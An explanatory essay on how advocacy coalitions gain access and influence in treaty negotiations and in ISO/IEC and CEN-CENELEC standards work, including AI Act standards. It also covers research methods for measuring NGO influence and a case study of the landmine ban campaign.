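# How advocacy coalitions gain influence in AI standards bodies and treaty drafting

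## How are treaties and standards written, and where can outsiders enter?

An advocacy coalition is a set of organisations and individuals that coordinate over years to change a rule on a matter of principle or public interest. Some coalitions work on treaties, which governments negotiate and which bind the states that join them. Others work on technical standards, which committees of experts write and which companies may choose to follow. Neither a campaigner at a treaty conference nor an expert in a standards working group has a vote, but the expert may take a more direct part in the drafting. Diplomats may settle the wording of a treaty article behind closed doors while the campaigner waits outside, where her best hope is that a friendly delegate has her paper. The expert may serve as editor of a standard on, say, risk management for AI systems, and type the agreed wording into the draft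 during the group's video call.

Both have some access, meaning the right or opportunity to attend, speak, see documents or submit text. Agenda-setting goes further and means deciding which subjects, and which draft, a body works on. Influence is a change in an agenda, a position or a text that would not have occurred without the coalition. Rules of procedure determine who has access and, to a degree, who can set the agenda, but they are not evidence of influence. An organisation may attend every meeting for a decade without changing the text, or change a clause through one delegate without attending any.

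### A treaty, from mandate to ratification

A multilateral treaty normally starts with a mandate, a decision that sets out what a negotiating body may produce and by when. Only governments can formally propose a mandate and vote on it, for instance in the UN General Assembly or at a meeting of the parties to an existing treaty. Accredited non-governmental organisations can attend many of these meetings as non-voting observers and may get a few minutes to speak, usually after the states. A coalition that wants a new treaty therefore needs at least one government to propose the mandate. It also needs to check the mandate's wording, since a mandate to "consider" a subject does not commit anyone to producing a text.

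The chair of the talks often writes the first draft, sometimes with a core group of a few states that lead the effort and may work closely with a campaign. Delegations propose amendments, and contested words stay in square brackets until the delegations agree to delete either the brackets or the words. Observers can usually sit in the plenary sessions and hand out papers, but their papers don't count as proposals until a state takes them up. Much of the bargaining happens in small drafting groups and informal consultations, which chairs commonly close to observers. A campaigner or an academic can still get into these meetings if a government puts them on its own delegation. They then sit behind the country's nameplate and can speak for it if the head of the delegation agrees.

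The number of governments a coalition has to win over depends on the rule for adopting a text. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), an international conference adopts a text by a vote of two-thirds of the states present and voting, unless the same majority chooses another rule. If 120 states vote, 80 can adopt a treaty text and 41 can block it. Many standing bodies instead work by consensus, so a single state can block a text by formally objecting. Because of this difference, campaigns have sometimes moved talks to another forum.

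After adoption, states sign and then ratify. Signature alone normally commits a state only to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. Ratification binds the state once enough states have ratified for the treaty to enter into force. The text no longer changes at this point, but outsiders are in a better position than before, because in many countries parliament has to approve the treaty and campaigners can make their case to legislators like anyone else.

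### An international standard, from proposal to publication

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are associations of national standards bodies, which represent their countries and cast their votes. For each international committee, national "mirror committees" set their country's position and nominate its experts. Companies, ministries and civil-society groups can join these mirror committees, typically for a fee, according to Pouget, Holtman and Emborg's (2025) guide to standards under the EU's AI Act. A public-interest group that wants to change a country's vote has to do so through that country's mirror committee.

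In practice, few outsiders take part. ECOS's *Greater civil society and SME inclusion in international standardisation* (2025), a report led by an environmental organisation with the European standards bodies among its supporters, cites an internal ISO assessment in which consumer interests make up less than 1% of the stakeholders recorded in technical bodies.

The joint procedures of ISO/IEC (2026) distinguish P-members, national bodies that participate actively in a committee and must vote, from O-members, which receive documents and can comment and attend meetings. Work starts with a new work item proposal, which can come from a national body, the committee's secretariat, another committee, ISO or IEC management, or an outside organisation with the highest grade of liaison status. The proposer nominates the project leader and should make every effort to supply a first working draft. Whoever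 brings a competent draft can set the agenda, because that draft fixes the structure and definitions on which everyone else comments.

To pass, the proposal needs approval from two-thirds of the P-members that vote. At least four of the countries in favour must also commit experts, or five if the committee has 17 or more P-members. A proposal with wide support can therefore fail because too few countries will provide experts.

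A working group then writes the text. Its members are individual experts, and those appointed by a national body act in a personal capacity rather than for their country. Once the group agrees on a draft, the whole committee has eight weeks by default, and 16 at most, to comment on it. ISO and IEC regard this as the main stage for settling technical content, although the chair may skip it once the convenor or project leader confirms that the experts agree. The committee must respond to every comment but may reject it.

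At the enquiry stage, the draft goes to all national bodies, including those not on the committee, for a 12-week vote. According to ISO, national bodies make the text available to the widest possible range of stakeholders in their countries and base their votes on the comments they collect. This is probably the best time for a group without a seat on any committee to be heard. But by then the document's structure is about two years old or more in many projects, and reviewers tend to get words changed more easily than chapters.

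The working group goes through the comments and revises the draft. If the draft has passed and nobody has made technical changes, it goes straight to publication. Otherwise it usually goes to a final six-week vote, in which countries can accept or reject the text but can no longer change its technical content. ISO and IEC automatically cancel a project that has not reached this final stage after 36 months, with one possible extension of up to 12 months, so opponents who cannot win an argument may still be able to stop a project by delaying it.

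"Consensus" has a looser meaning in these committees than in treaty talks. ISO and IEC define it as general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the concerned interests". The committee's leadership judges, case by case, which interests are important and whether opposition is sustained. It must try in good faith to resolve such opposition, but it may record the objection and proceed, and the dissenter can then appeal but has no veto.

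### The posts and their powers

A committee's secretariat and chair are worth holding because of the discretion they carry. A national body holds the secretariat and appoints the person who runs it. The secretariat draws up agendas, prepares committee drafts and proposes, with the chair, what to do after each round of comments. It also nominates the chair, who serves up to six years at first and nine at most. The chair has no vote but decides whether consensus exists and whether a draft moves on to the enquiry. After the enquiry, the chair chooses between publication, another vote and a rewrite. Two P-members who disagree with that choice can force a discussion at a meeting.

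Within a working group, the convenor chairs the sessions and may invite a guest expert to up to two meetings. ISO and IEC convenors serve terms of up to three years, renewable without limit, so they can stay longer than many delegates. The project leader manages one document throughout its development and also edits it if the committee doesn't appoint a separate project editor. All three must set aside their national position, and the editor must follow the group's instructions. The editor has little formal power but can still influence the text by turning loose discussion into a draft sentence, which tired colleagues are more likely to amend than replace.

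### Entry without a country: liaisons and the Annex III organisations

An organisation that does not want to depend on a national body can apply to become a liaison organisation, which may contribute and comment without a vote. ISO and IEC offer three categories. Category A works at the level of the whole committee: its holders attend meetings, see all documents, propose new work and appoint experts, who may become convenors or project leaders. Category B gives intergovernmental organisations access to committee documents and lets them observe meetings. Category C admits an organisation to a single working group, where it participates fully in the drafting but cannot supply the convenor or the project leader. (The rule on editors asks only that they belong to the group, which appears to leave that post open.)

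The conditions for liaison status keep many campaigns out. Every applicant must be not-for-profit, show relevant competence and have a process for consulting stakeholders and reaching decisions by consensus. For category A it must also be a legal entity with members worldwide or across a broad region, so a small expert institute with no members can generally get only category C. The national body of the country where the applicant has its headquarters can object, which sends the case to ISO's or IEC's technical management board. Two-thirds of the P-members who vote must then approve the application. ECOS points out that an organisation has to repeat this process for each committee it wants to join.

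European standards bodies give a few groups more access. CEN, the European Committee for Standardization, and CENELEC, its electrotechnical counterpart, also work through national delegations, and their joint committee JTC 21 writes the standards for the AI Act. But Annex III of EU Regulation 1025/2012 provides for four kinds of European organisation with EU funding. Currently these are ANEC for consumers, ECOS for the environment, ETUC for workers and SBS for small firms. According to ECOS, they can join any CEN or CENELEC technical body without applying, as observers in committees and as experts with equal rights in working groups.

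Annex III organisations also have a right of Opinion, which CEN and CENELEC granted to three of them from 2017 and to SBS from September 2024. They can file a formal Opinion on a draft at the enquiry and again at the final vote. All voters can see it while the ballot is open, and the committee must consider it. Under CEN's *Effective participation of Annex III Organizations in Standardization*, however, the Opinion is not part of the ballot and does not count towards the result, and an organisation that wants different wording must submit an ordinary comment. A visible objection may still embarrass a committee or sway an undecided national body.

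| Participant | Meetings | Text | Drafting posts | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observer at treaty talks | Plenary sessions, often not drafting groups | Papers with no formal standing | None | No |
| Expert from a national standards body | Working group | Drafts and comments | Open | No (the national body votes) |
| ISO/IEC category A liaison | Committee and working groups | Drafts, comments, new work proposals | Convenor, project leader | No |
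| ISO/IEC category B liaison | Committee, observing | Comments | None | No |
| ISO/IEC category C liaison | One working group | Drafts and comments | Not convenor or project leader | No |
| Annex III organisation in CEN-CENELEC | Committee as observer, working groups as expert | Drafts, comments, Opinions | Equal rights with other experts | No |

The European arrangement has a gap when standards originate in ISO or IEC. Under cooperation agreements with the two bodies, CEN and CENELEC can adopt international standards as European ones, and they often do. By June 2023, 34.4% of CEN's standards came from ISO and 74.4% of CENELEC's from IEC. ECOS argues that the inclusiveness rules of the EU regulation do not cover work that ISO or IEC leads. An Annex III organisation can still comment when the text passes through a European committee, but by then people elsewhere have already written it. ECOS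 is one of the four Annex III organisations and has an obvious interest in making this argument, but the argument follows from the rules, since in ISO and IEC these organisations have to apply for liaison status like any other.

### The European route

A proposal for a European standard may come from a national body, a technical committee, the European Commission or a European trade, professional or scientific organisation. CEN-CENELEC's *Internal Regulations Part 2* (2026) requires at least five members to commit to participating. A working group writes the draft, and the committee's chair judges whether there is enough consensus to send it out for enquiry. The enquiry combines public comment with a vote and lasts 12 weeks, or 16 if a member asks for more time beforehand. An eight-week formal vote follows, unless the enquiry was positive and the committee accepted no technical changes. In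 this vote, national bodies can approve, disapprove or abstain, but they cannot make approval conditional on an amendment.

Much of the bargaining happens during comment resolution, between the two votes. National bodies often ask for opposite changes. Pouget and colleagues explain that the experts can look for a compromise or reject a comment, at the risk that the country that made it votes no in the final round. They can also drop the disputed material altogether. That last option should worry a coalition, because determined opponents can get a safety requirement removed without winning the argument against it. A committee may hold a second enquiry if the first goes badly, but not a third.

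Once CEN or CENELEC adopts a European standard, its members must publish the standard unchanged as a national standard, normally within six months, and withdraw any conflicting national standards. ISO members, by contrast, may adopt an international standard nationally but are not required to.

### How many votes pass a draft, and how many block it

At ISO and IEC, each country has one vote. To pass the enquiry and the final vote, a draft needs two-thirds of the votes cast by P-members to be in favour, and no more than a quarter of the votes cast by all national bodies to be negative. Abstentions and negative votes without technical comments do not count, so a country that objects on principle has to express its objection in technical terms.

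Suppose 30 P-members vote and no other country does. Opponents need eight noes to defeat the draft, even if the other 22 countries vote yes, because a draft fails when more than a quarter of all votes are against it. Under the two-thirds requirement alone, they would need 11. If ten countries from outside the committee also vote, all in favour, the total rises to 40 and opponents need 11 noes. But if six of those ten vote no and five P-members join them, the draft fails with 11 noes out of 40, although 25 of the 30 P-members supported it.

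To pass a CEN vote, a draft needs 55% of the votes cast, and the countries in favour must hold at least 65% of the population of all countries that voted. For standards that the Commission has requested, CEN counts the votes twice, once across all 34 members and once across the 29 "Blue-type" members, which come from the EU states, Norway and Iceland. The CEN-CENELEC rules include a table of the weights.

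- **By number.** Sixteen yes votes reach 55%, so 14 noes block. The 14 least populous countries have about 43 million inhabitants out of 456 million, under a tenth of the total, and could stop a draft together.
- **By population.** Opponents need more than 35%. Germany and France have 33.3% between them, which is not quite enough. With Austria they reach 35.3%, and the draft fails although 26 of 29 countries approve it.

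In the second case, the same three countries hold only 25.7% of the population of all 34 members, so the full membership's vote is positive if the other 31 vote yes. When the full membership votes yes and the 29 vote no, CEN's *Voting policy* treats the draft as pending. The committee discusses it within two weeks, then the technical board takes it up. If the board finds no consensus, the Blue-type members decide by a weighted vote. At the enquiry stage, the committee can instead revise the draft and wait for the formal vote. If the 29 vote yes and the full membership votes no, the draft passes.

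CENELEC uses its own formula, which requires a simple majority of members plus 71% of weighted votes. Germany, France and Austria could not block approval there by voting no, because together they hold only 68 of the 29 countries' 333 weighted votes. They would need Italy to vote no as well.

A coalition that hopes to stop a bad draft could therefore concentrate on the mirror committees of three or four well-chosen countries. Getting a good clause in is harder, because a failed vote sends the text back or ends the project, and the same working group still chooses any replacement wording. Threatening a no vote is probably most effective during comment resolution, when the experts still have time to change the text to avoid one.

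### How a voluntary standard acquires legal force

Most standards are voluntary, and in the EU they formally remain so even when they support a law, but the European Commission can give them legal effect. It first issues a standardisation request, which tells the European standards bodies which legal requirements the standards should cover and by when. The bodies may refuse, but they usually accept. Commission officials observe the drafting meetings but do not write text. After a standard is published, the Commission assesses it against the law and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, anyone who follows the standard has a presumption of conformity with the legal requirements it covers. The Commission says this shifts the burden of proof to public authorities, who must show that a product does not conform.

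A company can ignore the standard and work out what the law demands, but it then has to show on its own that it complies. Many firms will prefer the presumption of conformity that comes with following the standard, so the wording of a cited standard can shape practice much as the wording of the law does. Under the regulation governing this system (European Union, 2012), legislators should define essential requirements precisely so that the standards bodies don't misinterpret them.

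The AI Act leaves much for standards writers to interpret. Providers of high-risk systems must reduce the remaining risk to a level "judged to be acceptable", and Pouget and colleagues note that a standard could settle to whom it must be acceptable, how to make that judgement and whether to consult the people affected. Consumer and human-rights groups would care about each of those answers, and members of a working group will write the first draft of them.

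When the Commission assesses a published standard, such a group can also argue that the standard falls short of the law and that the Commission should not cite it. Where standards are late, the AI Act allows the Commission to set its own "common specifications" as interim guidance. Neither route requires a committee seat or any national votes, but both depend on officials who are under pressure to have the standards ready.

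## How can one tell whether a coalition changed a text?

More than 30,000 people, about 20,000 of them from civil society, attended the UN climate conference in Copenhagen in December 2009. Diplomats had been preparing an agreement for six to eight weeks a year. *The influence of academics as insider-nongovernmental actors* (Rietig, 2011) describes how heads of state then discarded the prepared text and a small group of governments drafted the Copenhagen Accord instead. An organisation that had spent the year getting its wording into the official draft could have lost all of that wording.

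Researchers don't always follow a group's efforts through to the final text. Andresen and Gulbrandsen, who studied green groups' role in climate compliance, complain that studies of non-governmental organisations (NGOs) often confuse influence with access, activities or resources. Those are easier to count, but they can understate or overstate influence. Dür points out in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (2008) that a group may lobby very little because officials have already anticipated its objections. The European Commission, for instance, probably considers how farm lobbies will react before proposing any reform of agricultural policy. Another group may lobby hard for a hopeless cause because this attracts members.

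A campaign's own claim of victory is weak evidence that it changed a text. The campaign may be right, but it has members and funders to impress, while the officials it lobbied like to say that they made up their own minds. Some groups play down their influence to avoid provoking opponents into organising. In EU trade policy, Dür notes, NGOs complain that they have little influence compared with business, and business lobbyists make the same complaint about NGOs, so at least one side must be wrong. People also misremember honestly, for example by linking unconnected events into a story in which they played a part.

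### Betsill and Corell's framework

In *NGO Influence in International Environmental Negotiations*, the political scientists Betsill and Corell (2001) proposed a more systematic approach. They define NGO influence as intentionally transmitting information that alters negotiators' behaviour. An analyst therefore has to find a message, a change in behaviour and a connection between the two. The definition excludes power like the farm lobby's, where officials adjust before anyone has sent a message, but small advocacy groups rarely have such power.

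The two scholars first applied the framework to the Desertification Convention and the Kyoto Protocol, then developed it further in a book they edited, *NGO Diplomacy* (2008). According to Rietig, the later version has five indicators, three for the negotiating process and two for its outcome. The table adds the kind of evidence an analyst would need for each indicator.

| Indicator | What to compare | What would connect a change to the coalition |
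|---|---|---|
| Issue framing (process) | How delegates described the subject before and after the coalition's work | Delegates start using its terms after reading its papers |
| Agenda-setting (process) | Which items were up for discussion before and after | A government proposes an item after the coalition briefs it |
| Positions of key actors (process) | A government's early and later instructions or statements | Notes or messages give the coalition's argument as the reason |
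| Procedural issues (outcome) | Earlier drafts and the final text on, say, who may attend future meetings | A trail from the coalition's paper through a state's proposal to the text |
| Substantive issues (outcome) | Earlier drafts and the final text on duties and definitions | The same trail, and reason to think the clause would otherwise have failed |

The analyst then gives an overall rating. Influence is low if NGOs tried to shape the talks but succeeded on no indicator, moderate if they shaped the process in some respect, and high if the analyst can also link their participation to the outcome. These grades are coarse, since a coalition that shortened one deadline and a coalition that supplied half the treaty could both get a "high". Rietig adds that in talks as complex as the climate negotiations, an analyst can infer little about a group's overall influence from its effect on a single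 issue. This limitation matters less for a campaign that only wants one clause.

Separating influence on the process from influence on the outcome can resolve some disputes. Giese's undergraduate thesis, *The Role of NGOs in International Climate Governance* (2017), contrasts two scholars' views of the 1992 climate convention. Bas Arts argued that NGOs had not influenced its substance, but Peter Newell credited them with helping to create a public expectation that a convention would be ready to sign at that year's Rio summit. If both are right, the NGOs had moderate influence.

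### Process tracing and the counterfactual

Researchers mostly find the connections in the table's last column by process tracing, which means reconstructing each step between a suspected cause and an outcome. They look at what a group wanted, whom it approached, how officials responded and how much of its position survived. Dür's example is a 1995 study in which Maria Green Cowles argued that the European Round Table of Industrialists, a group of business leaders, influenced the Single European Act, the treaty that relaunched European integration in the 1980s. Her evidence was the group's access to key decision-makers, the reappearance of its ideas in their decisions and the timing of its activities.

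Those are reasonable clues, but alone they would look much the same if the governments had wanted the treaty all along. Better evidence is hard to explain without the coalition's influence, such as a dated email in which a delegate asks the coalition for wording, or a drafting mistake that appears first in the coalition's paper and then in the state's proposal.

A coalition changed a text if the text would have been different without it. Nobody can observe that alternative text, but an analyst can estimate it from the last draft before the coalition intervened, what the coalition's allied government proposed in other talks without it, and whether anyone else was asking for the same thing. Without the coalition, the text might have ended up worse for its cause than the earlier draft. A coalition whose clause gets weaker with every draft may therefore still have had influence, by stopping opponents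 from deleting the clause altogether.

Dür thinks process tracing tends to underestimate influence, because researchers may treat a missing document as a sign that nothing happened. This is a serious problem in treaty talks, where much of the drafting happens in closed groups. Standards committees should leave better records, since they must respond to every comment. Anyone who can obtain the comment file can see who asked for a change and what the committee did with it, but not what an expert told the editor informally.

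Even with a full record, researchers may disagree about what counts as a lot of influence. An oil companies' forum opposed a European fund to compensate for oil pollution damage, and the EU did not set one up. The forum also succeeded in having decisions moved to the international level. The case study nevertheless concluded that the forum was not particularly influential, because it had only affected technical questions. Dür objects that a group which achieved its aims should count as highly influential. He seems to be right, especially since affecting technical questions is often all that a coalition in a standards committee wants.

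### Preference attainment

A second method ignores the trail and measures how near the outcome lies to what a group wanted. Gerald Schneider and Konstantin Baltz, for example, studied how interest groups in four countries affected their governments' positions on 15 European Commission proposals. They calculated influence as a difference between two distances:

influence = |group's ideal − ministry's initial position| − |group's ideal − final national position|

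A positive result means that the government moved towards the group's position. The method works even when all the lobbying was secret, and researchers can apply it to many decisions at once. But Dür expects it to overestimate influence, because it also gives a group credit for luck or for the work of a more powerful ally. Researchers also need to know what the group really wanted, since a campaign may ask for one day when it would settle for three.

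*Measuring Lobbying Success Spatially* (2014) shows that assessments of lobbying success depend on whether researchers consider the reversion point, which is what happens if no new rule passes. Suppose a rule's strictness runs from 0 to 10, the existing rule is at 2 and the new one ends up at 6. A trade association that wanted 5 looks more successful than a campaign that wanted 10, because the association is 1 point from its goal and the campaign is 4 points away. But compared with the existing rule, the new one is 4 points closer to the campaign's goal (the distance fell from 8 to 4) and only 2 points closer to the association's (from 3 to 1). Advocacy groups often take positions far from the centre, so measuring only the final distance tends to understate their success.

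### Asking the participants

Researchers can also ask people how much influence a group had. Dür calls the result "attributed influence". It is relatively simple to collect and in principle covers every channel, including ones that leave no documents, but it measures only perceived influence.

The largest such study discussed here is *NGO Influence in International Organizations*, by Tallberg, Dellmuth and colleagues (2015). Between December 2011 and July 2012, they approached a random sample of 900 NGOs involved in five organisations: the UN, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), the African Union, the Council of Europe and the Organization of American States. They interviewed the UN group by telephone (74% completed) and surveyed the rest online (34% completed). They collected 423 questionnaires, but some answers were missing, so the main analyses cover only 173 NGOs at the UN, 55 at UNEP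 and 57 at the three regional organisations combined. They counted business associations and trade unions as NGOs.

Respondents rated their own impact from 1 to 10 in the body where they were most involved. More than half of those at the UN, and three-quarters of those at UNEP, gave themselves 5 or less. Tallberg and colleagues then tested which factors were associated with higher ratings, holding other factors constant.

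- **Access.** This was the most consistent predictor. NGOs with many opportunities to take part rated their influence higher than NGOs with none, by about 1.6 points at the UN, 3.3 at UNEP and 3.6 at the regional organisations.
- **Information.** At the UN, NGOs that very commonly supplied expertise or the views of affected people scored about 2.3 points higher than those that supplied neither. At UNEP, information seemed to help by improving access. There was no clear effect at the regional organisations, perhaps because NGOs there work more on human rights and security, where governments guard their control.
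- **Money and publicity.** Staff size made no systematic difference, and neither did mobilising public opinion. At the regional organisations, NGOs that relied more on publicity actually reported less influence, possibly because they turned to it after failing to get in.

Tallberg and colleagues explain the pattern as an exchange in which officials give NGOs access in return for information the officials can't easily produce themselves. Nineteen interviews with state and UN officials support this explanation. Most of the officials said that expertise, information about stakeholders and informal contacts make an NGO effective.

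This is encouraging for small expert groups, but the survey can't establish that access produces influence. The same person reported both, so an optimistic respondent would probably rate both highly. Officials may also invite groups because they are already influential. The researchers checked for exaggeration and found that NGOs that depend on membership fees did not rate themselves higher than others, but this check would not catch exaggeration common to all NGOs.

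### One clause with three possible sources

The methods can give very different answers, as an invented case shows. Governments are negotiating a treaty on AI incidents, and the chair's draft gives states ten days to report a serious one. In May, a coalition circulates a paper in which it asks for three days. In June, a government proposes three days in the same words, and in December the conference adopts them. The coalition announces a victory. A researcher then discovers that a group of legal experts had published a model text with identical wording a year earlier.

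If she uses preference attainment, with the chair's draft as the starting point, the coalition scores |3 − 10| − |3 − 3| = 7, the highest possible score. The government and the legal experts also score 7, as would an organisation that wanted three days but never sent anyone to the talks. If she uses the experts' text as the starting point, the deadline did not change and everyone scores 0.

Next the researcher asks the participants to rate the coalition's influence on the text out of 10. The coalition gives itself a 9. The delegate who made the proposal considers it her own idea and gives the coalition a 3. Other delegates, who remember seeing the coalition's staff in the corridors, give it a 7. Averaging these scores would be pointless, but the 7s are a reason to ask what the staff were doing there.

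She then traces the process and obtains the government's negotiating instructions, which date from April, recommend three days and cite the experts' text. The coalition's paper came out a month later, so it can't have caused the proposal. If the instructions had dated from late May, with the coalition's paper attached, the identical wording would have supported the opposite conclusion. She should also check who wrote the model text, because if coalition members were among the legal experts, their influence began a year before the talks she is studying.

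Finally, she learns that a second government had objected in September that three days was impracticable. Engineers from the coalition showed its delegate how companies already met such deadlines, and the delegate's notes give this as the reason for dropping the objection. Now there is a message and a changed position. Whether the coalition also changed the text depends on the adoption rule:

- If the talks ran by consensus, the objection would probably have kept the clause out, and Betsill and Corell's rating is high.
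- If adoption took two-thirds of 120 states and 100 already supported three days, the clause would have passed anyway, and the rating is moderate.
- If the September meeting had never happened, the rating would be low, although the coalition's clause is in the treaty word for word.

Dür recommends combining methods, partly because process tracing and preference attainment tend to err in opposite directions. Arts and Piet Verschuren have formalised a method that combines a group's view of its own influence with the views of other key players and the researcher's analysis. Dür offers no rule for resolving conflicting results. It seems sensible to give a dated document more weight than a rating, and to use ratings mainly to decide where to look for documents.

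### The campaigns that researchers study

Even a perfect account of one campaign is weak evidence about campaigns in general, because researchers don't choose their cases at random. Tallberg and colleagues observe that many of the most cited examples of NGO influence are campaigns by transnational networks, and that central works highlight their successes, such as the landmine treaty and the International Criminal Court. Dür notes that process-tracing studies favour conflicts that attracted much public attention, and that many give no reason for choosing a case.

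Imagine 20 campaigns, of which five succeed. All five have a friendly government leading the way, but so do 12 of the 15 that fail. Only five of the 17 campaigns with such an ally succeed, or 29%. The ally may well be necessary, but most campaigns that have one still fail. Someone who reads only about the successful campaigns will miss those failures and conclude that a friendly government is enough.

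Corell examined why scientific experts had so little influence on the Desertification Convention, even though the subject clearly called for expertise. Giese, citing Corell's other work, reports that NGOs were very influential in the same negotiations, helped by their shared interests and by meetings held to get their input. Comparing the two groups is more informative than studying another success, because both dealt with the same treaty and the same governments.

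The second bias is that campaigns tend to choose fights they can win. *NGO participation in global governance institutions* (2019), a study of 7,528 NGO participants in 42 institutions, finds that NGOs gravitate towards bodies that offer them bigger roles, and so more potential influence, whatever the income or political regime of their home country. If groups avoid closed bodies, a high success rate in open ones partly reflects good judgement about where to go. A coalition that uses the same methods in a less welcoming body should expect worse results.

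Case selection can also hide influence. Researchers who start from a list of Commission proposals will miss any that lobbyists killed before the Commission adopted them, and Dür warns that they will therefore underestimate influence. One remedy is to sample issues rather than campaigns. In a large American project, researchers asked randomly chosen lobbyists which issue they had worked on most recently, then tracked the resulting 98 issues. They found that a group's money was a weak predictor of success, and that business did only slightly better than other actors. But even this method only picks up issues that somebody lobbies on, so it misses the causes that campaigners decline to take up, which the political scientist Charli Carpenter has documented.

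## How did the landmine campaign help to write a treaty?

An antipersonnel mine explodes when a soldier or civilian steps on it or comes near it, and it can still do so 20 years after it was laid. According to Rutherford's *The Evolving Arms Control Agenda* (2000), all governments still agreed in 1994 that the weapon was legal. In December 1997, 122 of them signed a treaty that bans its use, production, stockpiling and transfer. The NGO coalition that had demanded the ban shared that year's Nobel Peace Prize with its coordinator, Jody Williams.

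### From six organisations to 122 signatures

Six NGOs founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in October 1992: Handicap International, Human Rights Watch, Medico International, the Mines Advisory Group, Physicians for Human Rights and the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation. All of them had seen what mines did to people in the countries where they worked. The campaign had no central office. *The International Campaign to Ban Landmines*, Williams's own account (1999), explains that members agreed on a common strategy and each then chose the work that suited its own country. By 1999 the campaign had more than 1,200 member organisations.

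The existing rules on mines were in a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty under which governments now also discuss autonomous weapons. The protocol restricted how armies could use mines but did not ban them. CCW members began reviewing the protocol in Vienna in September 1995 and finished in Geneva on 3 May 1996. They worked by consensus, and Russia, India, China and the United States would only discuss restrictions. The conference tightened the rules, but mines remained legal.

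The campaign had meanwhile asked governments that favoured a ban to identify themselves as a group. Several did, and met the campaigners in Geneva that spring. Williams remembers the first meetings as tentative, because some NGOs feared that the governments would take over the effort to weaken it. On the last day of the review conference, Canada offered to host a strategy meeting in October. Austria, Norway and South Africa worked closely with Canada in the core group that formed around this effort.

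Seventy-four states came to Ottawa in October 1996, and 50 signed a declaration in favour of a ban at the "earliest" opportunity. Lloyd Axworthy, Canada's foreign minister, then invited them back in December 1997 to sign a finished treaty. The campaigners gave him a standing ovation. *The Ottawa Process* (Collins, 1998), a review of the first studies of the campaign, recounts that many diplomats were appalled, including some who wanted a ban. But these governments had just publicly declared that they wanted a ban soon, so refusing a date was awkward.

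Austria wrote the draft treaty, and governments discussed it at a series of meetings in 1997. The campaign gave the governments analysis and held its own conferences in Africa, Asia, Europe and Latin America to win over more states. The final negotiations opened in Oslo in September, under rules that let the conference adopt the text by a two-thirds majority instead of by consensus.

The United States joined the negotiations only at this stage and presented five demands as a take-it-or-leave-it package. It wanted an exception for Korea, a later entry into force, a different definition of an antipersonnel mine, stricter verification and a right to withdraw in a national emergency. Its main concern, apart from Korea, was to keep "mixed" systems that lay antitank and antipersonnel mines together. The campaign rejected the whole package, and most governments also disliked it.

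Canada wavered. Axworthy had hinted at "transitional measures" for Korea, and in the final hours his delegation supported giving the Americans more time. Valerie Warmington, a member of the delegation, chaired Mines Action Canada, the national coalition of NGOs. She told her colleagues in Ottawa what was happening, and they issued a press release accusing Canada of selling out the treaty. The conference adopted the text on 18 September without the American exceptions. Countries signed the treaty in Ottawa on 3 December, and it entered into force on 1 March 1999.

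### Which methods mattered?

At first, the campaigners' main advantage was knowing more about mines than most officials did. Rutherford notes that most of the literature on the legality of mines appeared after 1992. Field hospitals could supply figures that no ministry had. For example, surgeons needed about 103 units of blood for every 100 people injured by mines, compared with 45 for every 100 wounded overall. The campaign also brought survivors to conferences, and newspapers and ministers repeated their stories.

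Some of the best-known estimates of the number of mines in the ground were wrong. The US State Department estimated 80 to 110 million in 1994 and 59 to 69 million in 1998, according to the notes to *The Evolving Arms Control Agenda*. Governments had already signed the treaty when the lower estimate came out. The error seems to have done the campaign little harm, probably because the case for a ban rested on what mines did to people and not on their exact number.

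The campaign demanded a ban on all antipersonnel mines, for everyone and in all circumstances. Under the laws of war, an attack is illegal if it would harm civilians out of proportion to its military purpose. Campaigners argued that nobody who lays a mine can make this judgement, because nobody knows who will be there when it explodes. Robert Sherman of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency replied that shells and bombs can't tell a child from a soldier either. That is true, but a gunner can at least decide when to fire, and Sherman conceded that mines stay dangerous long after a war.

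The campaign's leaders argued that the limited value of mines did not justify their human cost. They never claimed that mines were useless, and they tried to avoid a longer argument about battlefield utility. Such an argument would have favoured defence ministries, and the core group feared that it would push the subject back into the consensus forums.

When opponents of landmines needed a military argument, they found military officers to make it. In March 1996 the International Committee of the Red Cross published a study of 26 conflicts since 1940, which found that antipersonnel mines had not played a major role in deciding any of them. More than ten serving and retired officers from nine countries endorsed its conclusions. In April the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation paid for a full-page letter to President Clinton in the *New York Times*, signed by 15 retired military leaders,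 including Norman Schwarzkopf, who had commanded the coalition in the 1991 Gulf War.

The letter did not bring the United States into the treaty. Sixteen senior officers, including the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote to the Senate to support keeping mines until the army had a replacement. The Red Cross study was more useful in Canada, where the foreign ministry promoted it as a military view to counter the defence ministry. Retired officers may therefore help most where part of a government already wants to act and needs military support for its position.

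Three procedural choices reinforced each other:

- **Changing the forum.** In the CCW or the Conference on Disarmament, the UN's permanent negotiating body in Geneva, one government could stop a ban. Mexico blocked an attempt to put mines on the Conference's agenda in 1997. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council all opposed the Ottawa Process, but they had no means of stopping other states from meeting.
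- **Inviting the willing.** The core group asked states to endorse the aim of a ban before they took part in writing it. This filter was imperfect, since the United States had signed the October 1996 declaration, but it kept out most governments that wanted no treaty at all.
- **Majority voting.** Opponents at Oslo had no veto, and the filter had left them too few allies to block the text by voting against it.

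Majority voting among all CCW members would have been riskier for the campaign, because opponents and their allies would have taken part. Inviting willing states but keeping the consensus rule would have been even worse, because the United States could have vetoed the text or obtained the exceptions it wanted.

The campaign also took part in the Oslo conference. Williams says that its presence made it harder for governments to trade away the ban, and that the final treaty was stronger than the draft. But campaigners were kept out of some expert meetings and sat in the corridor. On the last night, Warmington's place on the Canadian delegation was probably more useful than the campaign's own seat, because through it the campaign learned of a concession while there was still time to protest. Her organisation was willing to attack the Canadian government even though she was on its delegation,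 which a group worried about being invited back might not have done.

### Did the campaigners or the governments do the decisive work?

Rutherford, a landmine survivor who had testified before the US Senate in 1994, gives most of the credit to the NGOs. He distinguishes two levels of agenda-setting, where the "agenda" is whatever the media and the public consider important. First, the NGOs used casualty figures and survivors' stories to get people to think about mines at all. Then they got governments to see mines as a humanitarian question rather than a military one. That brought doctors, aid workers and human-rights lawyers into a discussion that defence officials had previously had among themselves. The campaign also encouraged governments to compete for leadership. In Rutherford's view, all this shortened the negotiations from the usual decades to about 14 months.

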